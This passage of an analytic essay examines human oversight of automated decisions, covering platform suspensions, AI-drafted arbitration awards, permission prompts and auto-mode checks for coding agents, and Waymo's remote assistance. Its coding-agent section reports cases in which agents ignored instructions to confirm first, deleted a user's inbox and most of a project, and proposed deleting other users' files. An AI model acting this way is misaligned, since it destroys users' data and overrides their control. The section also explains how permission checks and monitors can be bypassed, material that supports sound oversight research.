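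About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms. In most countries they can't yet rely on the directive against a private company, because a directive generally creates duties for companies only through national law. The GDPR applies directly, so a driver in Berlin can still use Article 22. But he will probably have to argue about whether the human review was real, a question the directive was meant to make less important.

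### Whether required review legitimises bad systems

The best-known critic of such rules is Ben Green of the University of Michigan, who helped run the risk-score experiments that Baum and Laux cite. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others demand meaningful human input. He argues that people can't reliably do what any of these policies expect, because they often fail to notice when an algorithm is wrong and often make the result worse when they override it.

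Green's second claim is that if oversight doesn't work, a rule that requires it gives false reassurance, and governments will adopt flawed systems that they might otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the official who was supposed to catch it. Green would instead make agencies show that an algorithm is suitable and that the planned oversight works in tests. The public could then review the case for the algorithm before the agency was allowed to use it.

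Green wrote about governments, but the argument applies to companies too. Uber defended its deactivations by citing its risk team, and the district court accepted them. The Court of Appeal examined the claim and rejected it, which answers Green by showing that the law can catch a token review. But the process is slow. More than two years after the first ruling, the drivers were still trying to get their explanation.

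Johann Laux accepts the evidence but draws a different conclusion in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023). He agrees that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, and proposes designing oversight around distrust of overseers, for example by having people decide collectively and limiting how long they serve. The Platform Work Directive partly matches Green's remedy. Platforms must evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved, and change or abandon a system that violates workers' rights. However, platforms carry out this evaluation themselves, when the system is already in use.

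Much of Green's evidence comes from people judging predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, with little information that the algorithm lacks. But a reviewer who phones Karim learns about the pharmacy, just as Michigan's agency learned new facts from some claimants when it contacted them. So the criticism is most convincing against rules that require only a human decision, including Article 10(5) on its own, and weaker against rules that also require the reviewer to hear from the person concerned.

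Publishing results would help show which kind a company has. The Digital Services Act already requires all but small platforms to report how many complaints they receive, how long they take to decide them and how often they reverse a decision. The Platform Work Directive doesn't require a similar public report on suspensions. A regulator could ask for one that includes the share of cases in which the reviewer spoke to the driver before deciding, a figure Uber could not give the court.

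## Arbitration: awards drafted by AI and signed by a person

In arbitration, the parties agree to have a private person, the arbitrator, settle their dispute in place of a judge. They can usually choose the arbitrator, unlike a driver, who can't choose who reviews his suspension. Courts enforce the arbitrator's decision, called an award, and rarely reconsider whether it was right.

The loser therefore has little protection against a bad award except the quality of the person who made it. Parties may pick an arbitrator who knows their industry, has long experience or is available soon. If software did the judging without their consent, they did not get what they agreed to, even if the award is good.

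### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a not-for-profit organisation, launched its "AI arbitrator" on 3 November 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes this as the first time a major arbitration institution has used an AI tool to generate awards. At first the tool took only two-party construction disputes that relied entirely on documents, according to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). These cases have no live witnesses, so nobody has to judge a witness's credibility from their manner. Both parties must opt in, or the case follows the AAA's usual procedure.

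Suppose a roofer claims $60,000 for extra work on a warehouse, and the owner refuses to pay because the contract required written approval for extras. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the roofer pays $2,500 to file the case, and the owner has ten business days to agree to the process. The two sides then take turns submitting arguments and evidence, first the roofer, then the owner, then the roofer again, with ten business days for each turn. The AI summarises the submissions, and both parties can comment on the summaries.

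The AI also picks the human arbitrator from the AAA's roster, though either party can object to the choice on grounds such as bias.

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes the remaining steps. The AI summarises the key issues, such as whether the owner approved the work, and the arbitrator can edit its list. It then analyses each issue, and she can comment on the analysis. Finally, it drafts an award with brief reasons, and she can approve, edit or rewrite any part before signing. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. The parties see the final award but not the analysis or the draft.

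The arbitrator is in the loop because there is no award until she signs it. Every case goes to her, so the process needs no trigger for handing cases to a person.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) is not quite consistent about who decides. Its web page says that only the human arbitrator decides the case, but under the rules the parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision". Its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the version in force at the launch, described the arbitrator's task as reviewing, validating and finalising that decision. By February 2026 the AAA had added "revising as needed". This was a sensible change of emphasis, since the arbitrator could already rewrite the draft under the earlier rules.

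The parties' check of the summaries is probably the best safeguard, because they know the case and have money at stake. If the summary omits an email in which the owner's site manager told the roofer to go ahead, the roofer will probably notice. But if the summary includes the email and the analysis gives it too little weight, he can't object, because he never sees the analysis. Only the arbitrator can catch that mistake, and she has to do it before she signs, because afterwards the rules let her correct clerical, typographical and calculation errors but not change her decision.

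### Promised savings and early use

The AAA trained the AI on its own construction awards. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the training data included arbitrators' reasoning from more than 1,500 cases, and people then helped calibrate the tool. Its drafts should therefore resemble what AAA arbitrators would write, including any mistakes they tend to share. If those arbitrators have been too strict about written approval, its drafts will be too, and a reviewer from the same roster may not notice. Similarly, in the fraud simulations, analysts who erred on the same cases as the model added little.

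The American Arbitration Association (AAA, 2025) forecast that cases would finish 20–25% sooner and cost at least 35% less. It published these figures in an information sheet almost a month before the launch, and Faegre Drinker attributes them to early testing. On its current web page, the AAA calls them "early results" and elsewhere on the page puts the cost saving at 35–45%. Sinnott, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, reports wider AAA estimates of 20–35% for time and 30–50% for cost.

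Akin's *International Arbitration* reports a more ambitious projection of 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. A 20–25% cut would leave 45 to 60 days. The rules also make 30 days unlikely unless the parties hurry or the AAA starts counting late. If everyone uses the full time allowed, the steps up to the roofer's reply take 40 business days, or eight weeks. The parties' own steps take up most of the time in such a case, and drafting the award faster doesn't shorten them.

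These forecasts were still untested on live cases four months after the launch. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the AAA's tool had not produced its first award as of March 2026, partly because both parties have to agree to use it. That requirement may remain a problem, since a party that benefits from delay has little reason to agree to a faster process.

The AAA has nevertheless extended the tool to commercial disputes since Quinn Emanuel wrote in May. It has also introduced a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding prediction based only on that party's documents. Parties wary of the AI arbitrator can agree at the start that the award will be only advisory, but a court won't then enforce it.

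Troutman Pepper Locke, another law firm, suggests judging the tool by its speed, its fees, the quality of its awards and the number of later challenges. Quality is the hardest of these to measure, but it is the only one that could show whether the human arbitrator's review improves the awards.

### The Quebec award with five invented authorities

In August 2025, three months before the AAA's launch, an arbitrator in Quebec issued an award that he seems to have drafted with AI. The Quebec Superior Court set the award aside in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026).

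The dispute concerned Centre de Santé Osman, which provides residential care for adults. It wanted about C$1.2 million from a public health authority for a period when it had beds available but received no payment. The authority refused in 2021. Under their agreement, Osman or ARIHQ, the association that represented it, had 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement, but ARIHQ sent one nearly three years later.

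The agreement also called for the parties to choose a single arbitrator from a list of ten names. They chose Michel Jeanniot, who heard them for half a day in July 2025 and dismissed the claim a month later because the notice was late.

Jeanniot supported his reasoning with an article by a legal scholar, three court judgments and an earlier arbitration award, none of which existed. The reference numbers for the judgments led to unrelated cases. The reference for the earlier award resembled that of a real decision, but that decision concerned a 30-day limit in Quebec's Labour Code, not one in a contract. Jeanniot relied on no other authorities, and his own award cited other cases only where he summarised the parties' arguments.

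Osman and ARIHQ also argued that the award was contrary to public policy, because Quebec law forbids contracts from changing the time limit for suing, which was three years here. The court rejected this argument, holding that an arbitrator's legal error does not justify setting an award aside, even when the error concerns a rule of public policy. Quebec's Court of Appeal had also upheld a similar contract term that required notice of a claim within 120 days.

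The award's outcome was therefore acceptable, and a new arbitrator may well dismiss the claim again. The court set the award aside because of how Jeanniot had produced it. If he had reached the same result through bad reasoning of his own, the award would probably have survived.

### Why the court found that he had delegated his judgement

The health authority objected that there was no expert evidence of AI use. The court replied that it needed only to be satisfied on the balance of probabilities. It inferred from the invented legal sources that Jeanniot had "delegated part of his decision-making power" and had failed to check the result (quotation as translated in Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026, *When AI Hallucinates the Law*).

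The invented authorities prove that Jeanniot did not check his citations, but he might have decided after the hearing that the claim was late and only then asked an AI system to find support.

The court answered that writing reasons is part of deciding. It quoted an earlier ruling that judges often discover their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. It also cited Canada's Supreme Court, which has said that writing reasons can lead to a better decision. If Jeanniot had looked for the three judgments and failed to find them, he might have reconsidered the case. The court relied on judges' experience, not experiments, but most people who have tried to write out an argument will recognise what it describes.

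The court gave other reasons against delegation: the parties had chosen Jeanniot, he had a duty to keep his deliberations secret, and the public might lose confidence in arbitration if machines made the decisions.

The court did not forbid arbitrators to use AI, and it saw nothing inherently wrong with a reliable AI tool. Arbitrators may use research assistants, clerks, translators and help with citations, and may consult colleagues, as long as they remain responsible for the reasons for the award. The court said an award might survive if the arbitrator had used AI very little or only on a less important issue. A court would have to consider how serious the breach was and how much it affected the award.

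The health authority also relied on rulings that upheld visa decisions by officers who had used a program called Chinook. But Chinook only displays an applicant's information more conveniently, and the evidence in those cases showed that the officers had made the decisions themselves. On this reasoning, a tool that arranges the evidence is much safer than one that writes the conclusion.

Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* says this is apparently the first time a state court has set aside an AI-drafted award. It says the ruling may guide courts elsewhere, because the ground closely matches one in the New York Convention, the main treaty on enforcing foreign awards. It also concludes that the use of AI alone would not have been enough to set the award aside if Jeanniot had verified his sources. I doubt that conclusion. If writing reasons is part of deciding, an arbitrator who lets an AI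 system write all of them has skipped part of deciding, even if he then checks the citations.

The parties lost far more time than the AI may have saved. The court set the award aside more than eight months after Jeanniot issued it and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

### What the arbitrator's signature shows

An arbitrator's signature shows who is responsible for an award, but not who weighed the evidence. Deactivations approved by Uber's risk team raised the same doubt about who had weighed the evidence.

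The AAA's process avoids some of the Quebec court's objections. The parties know about the AI and agree to let it make a preliminary decision, so they can't object that the arbitrator secretly delegated the work. The AI is also less likely to invent authorities. The AAA's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* says the association restricts its models to defined collections of documents and has them retrieve sources. The rules also confine the AI and the arbitrator to the arguments and evidence the parties submit.

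But the AI still writes the first draft of the reasons, and the parties' consent doesn't replace the thinking an arbitrator would have done while writing them. Akin warns that a party might claim the arbitrator exceeded her powers by using AI. Consent seems a good answer to that claim if she really reviewed the draft, because the parties agreed to her review as well as to the AI's work.

A party who suspected that the arbitrator had signed the draft unread would struggle to prove it. Under the rules, the parties never see the draft, may not ask her or the AAA's staff to testify, and can't hold her liable. Such protections are common in arbitration and prevent the losing side from suing or questioning the arbitrator. When an AI drafts the award, they also hide most of the evidence about whether the arbitrator judged the case.

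### How to detect an unread draft

Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI without a glaring sign such as an invented case. The American Arbitration Association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* lists hallucinated citations, unsupported conclusions and confident errors as known risks of AI without proper guidance. Anyone with a legal database can find an invented case in minutes, but finding an unsupported conclusion requires reading the evidence. As AI systems get better at citing real sources, the kind of error that exposed Jeanniot becomes rarer, but arbitrators are no more likely to read the file.

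The AAA can find this out more easily than the parties can. If it keeps each draft, it can compare the draft with the signed award and count how often arbitrators change the result, the sum awarded or only the wording. It could also record whether they opened the exhibits.

If arbitrators changed the result in none of several hundred cases, the AAA should have a random sample decided again without the drafts. The same kind of recheck would expose a token review of drivers. The AAA could publish the totals without revealing anyone's deliberations.

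### Deciding before seeing the draft

Arbitrators who review a finished draft are prone to automation bias. Suppose the AI's draft rejects the roofer's claim because he had no written approval. It quotes the right contract clause and cites real cases, but it leaves out the site manager's email. An arbitrator who reads only the draft will find the argument sound. She has to read the exhibits to discover the mistake, and nothing in the draft gives her a reason to.

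The arbitrator's fee may not pay for much reading. The $2,500 has to cover the AAA's administration as well as her work. If she received $1,500 of it and normally charged $400 an hour, that would pay for less than four hours of her time. In a commentary on Mondaq, a law firm says the safeguard depends on arbitrators examining the underlying case, and asks whether they can do this and still save time.

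Arbitrators who regularly use AI may check its drafts less carefully because they trust it more. *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), from the American Arbitration Association (AAA), reports a survey in which arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trusted it significantly more than those who don't. They may have learned that it works well, or people who already trusted it may use it more. The AAA gives its arbitrators special training in reviewing AI-generated analyses, according to its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*. This training may help if it includes drafts that are wrong.

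The remedy of having reviewers record their own view first would fit into the AAA's process between the AI's list of issues and its analysis. According to the law firm Dechert, the arbitrator already considers the case summary and the parties' comments before she directs the AI to write its analysis and draft. Before giving that direction, she could write two sentences on each issue and name the exhibit that persuaded her. She could finish quickly if the draft matched her view, and otherwise she would know which issues to re-examine and could write the reasons on those herself.

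The evidence for having arbitrators decide before they see the AI's draft is indirect. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi found that people are influenced by seeing an AI system's decision first. This doesn't show that deciding first makes them more accurate, because agreeing with the system is an improvement when the system is right. An arbitrator who has already put her decision in writing may also defend her own mistake against a better draft, which is the kind of harmful override Green warned about. The Quebec court's argument about writing reasons favours deciding first, but it comes from judges describing their own work.

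The delay would be small. If everyone uses the full time allowed, an AAA case takes at least 45 business days, so giving the arbitrator another five would lengthen it by about a ninth. The added cost matters more, because four extra hours at $400 would add $1,600 to a $2,500 fee. That is reasonable for a $60,000 claim but not for a $5,000 one.

The AAA could test the idea on closed cases by asking one group of arbitrators to review a finished draft, a second to record their own decision before seeing the draft, and a third to decide without one. Some drafts would contain a planted mistake, such as the missing email. The AAA could then compare how many mistakes each group made and how many hours it needed. If the arbitrators who saw the draft first did as well as the others, the AAA could keep its present procedure and offer it with more confidence.

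## Permission prompts for coding agents

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, writes and tests software by running commands on the programmer's computer. Most of these commands are harmless, but some delete files, change a live database or publish code. With a permission prompt, the agent pauses before running a command until the programmer allows or refuses it. A programmer may have to approve hundreds of commands in a day.

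Suppose a programmer named Priya asks an agent to tidy up a project. The agent reads the files without asking, then requests permission to run a command that would delete a folder. Priya can allow it once, tell the agent not to ask again about commands of that type, or refuse, in which case the agent tries something else. If she tells the agent not to ask again, it will run later such commands without her review.

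Permission prompts usually give the reviewer too little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show only the command, on a single line. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), Zhong, Liao and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. They point out that a command such as "python3 setup.py" looks routine but permits whatever code the script contains. Priya would have to open the script to find out what she was approving.

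### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Many users also switch prompts off, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with every prompt disabled.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for those who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (the work it does before it next stops), compared with 5% for newer users.

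As they gain experience, many users move from approving each action (human in the loop) to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (human on the loop). Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But monitoring only helps if the user has time to step in before the damage is done. Priya can redirect an agent that is spending twenty minutes on the wrong design, but a command that deletes a folder may finish before she has read it.

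### What a 97% approval rate proves

Anthropic thinks a 97% approval rate suggests that many users approve prompts reflexively. The rate alone can't show this, just as a high rate of upheld flags doesn't show that the people reviewing drivers' suspensions are approving them without checking. If 30 of Priya's 1,000 prompts are for harmful commands, she approves 97% if she refuses those 30, but also if she refuses 30 harmless commands and approves all the harmful ones. To tell these cases apart, someone has to know which commands were harmful.

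In one part of Yan's (2026) study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 people without software backgrounds approved or refused each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them. The participants approved 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the others, so they were paying some attention. The 40% overstates their carelessness, because one of the seven unnecessary actions was phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which few people would mind and 30 of the 34 allowed. Without that call, the figure is about 32%.

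A run of approvals does not show what a user wants. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue. A tool that stops asking about a type of command after ten approvals may be relying on the decisions its user thought about least.

### A test with dangerous commands

Anthropic has since measured how often reviewers catch dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did no actual harm. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Anthropic's automatic check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

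Auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused six of those. Requiring a person's approval as well as auto mode's would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers had no projects of their own to lose, so they had less reason to be careful than Priya does. But knowing that they were being evaluated, though not on what, may have made them more careful. Anthropic was also using the results to justify a new default in its own product. Still, even if real users caught four times as many of the dangerous commands as these testers did, they would miss nearly half.

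Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, although people who click quickly may also be more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt. Fatigue can't be the main problem, because testers failed to refuse about five in six dangerous commands even near the start.

### What auto mode stops and lets through

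In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code on its individual and team plans. In this mode, the agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without a check. A separate model checks most other actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because these might persuade the model to allow something dangerous. It judges most actions quickly and reasons at length only about those that look suspicious. The agent's autonomy is conditional, since it has to turn to the user if the model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

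How well the check works depends on how obvious the danger is. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 128 maintenance tasks. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files but doesn't say whose. The agent proposes to delete another user's files, and the automatic check allows it.

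| Test of Claude Code's automatic check | Bad actions allowed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands (Anthropic) | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |
| Real cases in which the agent exceeded its instructions (Anthropic) | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Actions outside limits that the user had not stated (Yang and colleagues) | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
| The same actions with the limits stated (Yang and colleagues) | 8% of 24 | 2% of 52 |

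The checks in the other two products did worse when the user had not stated the limits. Codex's check allowed 78 of 84 unauthorised actions, and Qwen Code's allowed 28 of 35. But 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions across the three products broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. Using a stronger model for the check did not reliably help. It did help to add a short statement of the limits, such as that the agent may delete only Alex's files in the development area. When the agents redid the tasks with these statements, they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs.

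This is a good argument for involving a person before the work starts. Priya knows which files belong to her colleagues, and a checking model can't work that out from a vague request. However, Yang and colleagues used the answer key to write the limits, and a real user would have to think of them without one.

People may also be reluctant to commit themselves in advance. In another part of Yan's study, 35 people set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Given the options "allow", "ask" and "never", they chose "ask" 81% of the time. An "ask" rule still leaves people to make the difficult decisions when each action comes up. Of the actions that went beyond the tasks, 60% went ahead in this group, compared with 40% among people who approved each action without rules. Some of the 35 joined later, outside the random assignment, so the difference may not be due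 to the rules.

Evidence from real use also favours auto mode, but less clearly. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect differences in their work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, which makes sense if these reviews are rare enough for people to do them carefully.

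### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

If reviewers get worse as prompts accumulate, asking them to approve more actions could make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, June 2026) explores this possibility in a simulation.

Turan labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, many of them deliberately hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. A language model then labelled the same actions three times, playing a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one who follows rules strictly. The three sets of labels had an agreement score of 0.52, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe. Real people might agree more or less, but some disagreement is likely because companies differ in how much risk they accept.

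In the simulation, each action has a risk score from 0 to 100, and the system escalates those at or above a set limit. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each review until the 65th, then stays at 20%. A dangerous action can get through because the system never escalates it or because the reviewer misses it.

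| Reviews before reliability falls | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the middle row, if the system escalates all 125 actions, the reviewer examines about 60 of them when tired and catches only one in five of the dangerous ones. If the system leaves out the 36% with the lowest scores, the reviewer examines 45 fewer actions and sees more of the rest while still alert. Some dangerous actions then go ahead unreviewed, but fewer than the tired reviewer would have missed.

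Turan acknowledges assuming this fatigue rather than measuring it, and the result follows from that assumption. If the reviewer never tired, escalating everything would always stop the most danger. When Turan treated the reviewer as perfect, cost-based thresholds like those for fraud alerts also led to escalating almost everything. The 64% and 42% figures depend on the assumed curve and on one small set of actions, so they are not suitable targets for any company.

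Anthropic's experiment supports the direction of the curve but not its starting point. The simulated reviewer catches everything at first, while Anthropic's testers caught about 17%. With reviewers like these, showing fewer prompts might at best keep detection near 17% rather than let it fall to 5%. A larger improvement would require questions that people read.

Turan also warns that someone who wants a harmful action approved can exploit an overloaded reviewer.

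### A deleted inbox and a deleted project

Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text, which an agent can fail to follow. A permission prompt is part of the software that carries out the agent's commands, so it would have paused the first deletion until she answered. She had asked for confirmation and noticed the deletions, so she would probably have refused and lost no messages.

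A permission prompt for deletions has to cover every way an agent can delete something. Zhong and colleagues found that many products check only for particular commands, so an agent can delete a file with a different command without triggering the prompt.

A permission prompt also has to be switched on. In another case from Zhong and colleagues' collection, a user of the coding agent Cursor turned off its delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. With the protection on, the user would have had a chance to refuse, but might well have approved the bad deletion along with dozens of good ones. A single prompt listing the folders and the number of files would have been easier to answer, as would a request for permission that covered only the duplicates and ended once they were gone.

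### Asking fewer and better questions

A company can reduce the number of prompts by sorting actions by risk and reversibility, and asking only about those that could do serious harm or can't be undone. In about a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic classed only 0.8% as irreversible. Asking about those alone would produce one prompt for every 125 actions. Claude made these classifications, and a command's text doesn't always show its effects, so the sorting will sometimes be wrong. Salerno and colleagues recommend that the prompt also show whether the user can reverse the action, which would help the user decide where to look closely.

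A company can also make more actions reversible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that sets aside all of an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agents noticed the damage and undid it themselves, and in the other three the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before while asking the user less. But YoloFS can't undo the leak of a password, so it still prompts the user before an agent reads sensitive files. It also can't recall an email or restore a database on another computer.

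Another approach is to run the agent in a sandbox, which limits what it can reach, for example to one folder with no internet access. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's figure that automatically approving commands inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. Zhong and colleagues found that sandboxes also block legitimate work, such as running a project's tests, and that repeated requests to step outside the sandbox lead some users to turn it off. The agent can also still damage files inside the sandbox by mistake.

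The user can also approve a plan instead of each step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual commands, according to Anthropic. This suggests that they read plans, but it doesn't show that they catch dangers, since they may reject a plan because they prefer another design. A plan gives little detail about the exact commands the agent will run, so the user still needs a sandbox or an automatic check in case the agent deletes the wrong folder halfway through.

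A clearer display alone may not make people more accurate at overseeing agents. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a design that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

A company can test whether its reviewers notice mistakes by planting some, as Anthropic did with its testers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes precedents in the United States. Airport security adds images of fake weapons to screeners' live X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories must process samples without being told the known results. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to test the staff who review their internal agents the same way, and say that none has published such a test.

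Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted errors in finished code instead of in prompts. Each of 36 programmers used a coding agent for six tasks, and in two of them the agent's code contained a flaw that the supplied checks did not detect. The programmers fixed the flaw in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they still rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so a company can't rely on reviewers' stated confidence. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on the tasks where they missed the flaw and 10.8 minutes on those where they found it, which is time that people answering a stream of prompts usually don't have.

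The share of flaws that programmers caught rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after Dissanayake and colleagues had shown them how their first solutions performed. The improvement may have come from this feedback or just from practice, but it is a reason to tell reviewers about each planted error soon afterwards. Alertness seemed to fade quickly. Programmers caught half of the hidden flaws that came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a task without any flaw came in between.

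A company needs many planted errors to judge one reviewer. Someone who catches six out of ten could have a true detection rate between about 30% and 85%, so early results are more informative about the team than about individuals. Pistillo and colleagues add that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so the measured rate probably overstates how many errors they catch in normal work.

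## Waymo's remote staff and the queue for human help

Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, employs remote staff to answer questions from its cars. In December 2025 the cars sent more questions than the staff could handle. A driverless car waiting for an answer may be stopped in the middle of a junction, whereas Priya's coding agent can wait while she is at lunch without affecting anyone else.

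### How a car gets help

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares remote help to phoning a friend. If the traffic cones at a building site stand in an unusual pattern, the car sends a remote worker a question about which lane they close. She looks at live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D model of what it has detected, rewinds the video if she needs to, and answers. In harder cases, she can tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path. In one of Waymo's examples, a worker guides a car onto a private driveway, which it would normally avoid, to let a truck through a narrow street.

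The car's own software does the driving throughout. It checks each suggestion from remote staff against current conditions and can reject or delay it, for example until a cyclist has passed. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that remote staff don't watch the cars and only respond to requests. In Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey, Ryan McNamara (2026) says that an answer takes seconds on average and that the car resolves most questions before anyone replies. Waymo also has a tool that lets a specially trained worker prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 the company had used it only in training.

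This is conditional autonomy. The remote worker is in the loop only when the car won't proceed without her answer. For most of a ride she isn't watching, so she isn't on the loop either.

The car's ability to reject bad advice is an incomplete safeguard. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information.

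In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half were in the Philippines and half in the United States, where the team that deals with collisions and the police was based. None of the seven companies Senator Markey questioned would disclose how often staff help their cars, but Waymo's figures put an upper limit on the time its staff spend helping. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply about 706,000 minutes of work a week, and Waymo provided 400,000 rides a week, so staff must have spent less than two minutes per ride on average. The staffing figure is now dated, because Waymo operated in six American cities then and in 15 by August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its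 glitches* (2026).

### The power cut of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut off electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car sent a request for remote staff to confirm that its choice was safe. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time, so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in the street for an answer and added to the congestion. Waymo then paused its service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

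City officials described the consequences at a hearing in March 2026. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 cars stopped for two minutes or longer. That would be half of Waymo's national fleet, so the figure may count stops instead of cars. According to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, by the city's transportation authority (SFCTA), Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. City dispatchers called Waymo's phone line for emergency services 31 times (KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*), and one spent 53 minutes on hold.

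It is unclear how many of the stopped cars needed remote help. Waymo told California's regulator that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car could have proceeded without it. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars could often have managed alone, though Waymo doesn't say how many of those crossings followed a confirmation. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called the episode an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. But the two overlap, because the cars sent their questions under a rule in the software.

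At the hearing, one city supervisor objected to relying on staff in the Philippines during an emergency. A message takes about 250 milliseconds to travel between a car and staff abroad, compared with 150 for staff in the United States, so distance adds little to a wait that lasts minutes.

Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they cross dark signals with less hesitation. It also trained its hotline staff further, created a system for handling the most urgent problems first, and improved its ability to add staff during an incident, although it would not say how many. Since July 2026, California law has required companies to let emergency services reach a person within 30 seconds. Information about power cuts would not have helped on 4 July, when, KQED reported, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks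 and blocked it for hours.

### How waiting times grow

If ten staff each need six minutes for a case, together they can handle 100 cases an hour. Even at 80 requests an hour, some may have to wait, because requests arrive unevenly and sometimes several come at once.

The standard tool for this calculation is the Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan staffing. It gives the chance that all staff are busy when a new request arrives. Dividing that chance by the spare capacity gives the average wait. At 80 requests an hour, the chance is 41% and the spare capacity is 20 requests an hour, so the average wait is 0.41/20 of an hour, or 1.2 minutes.

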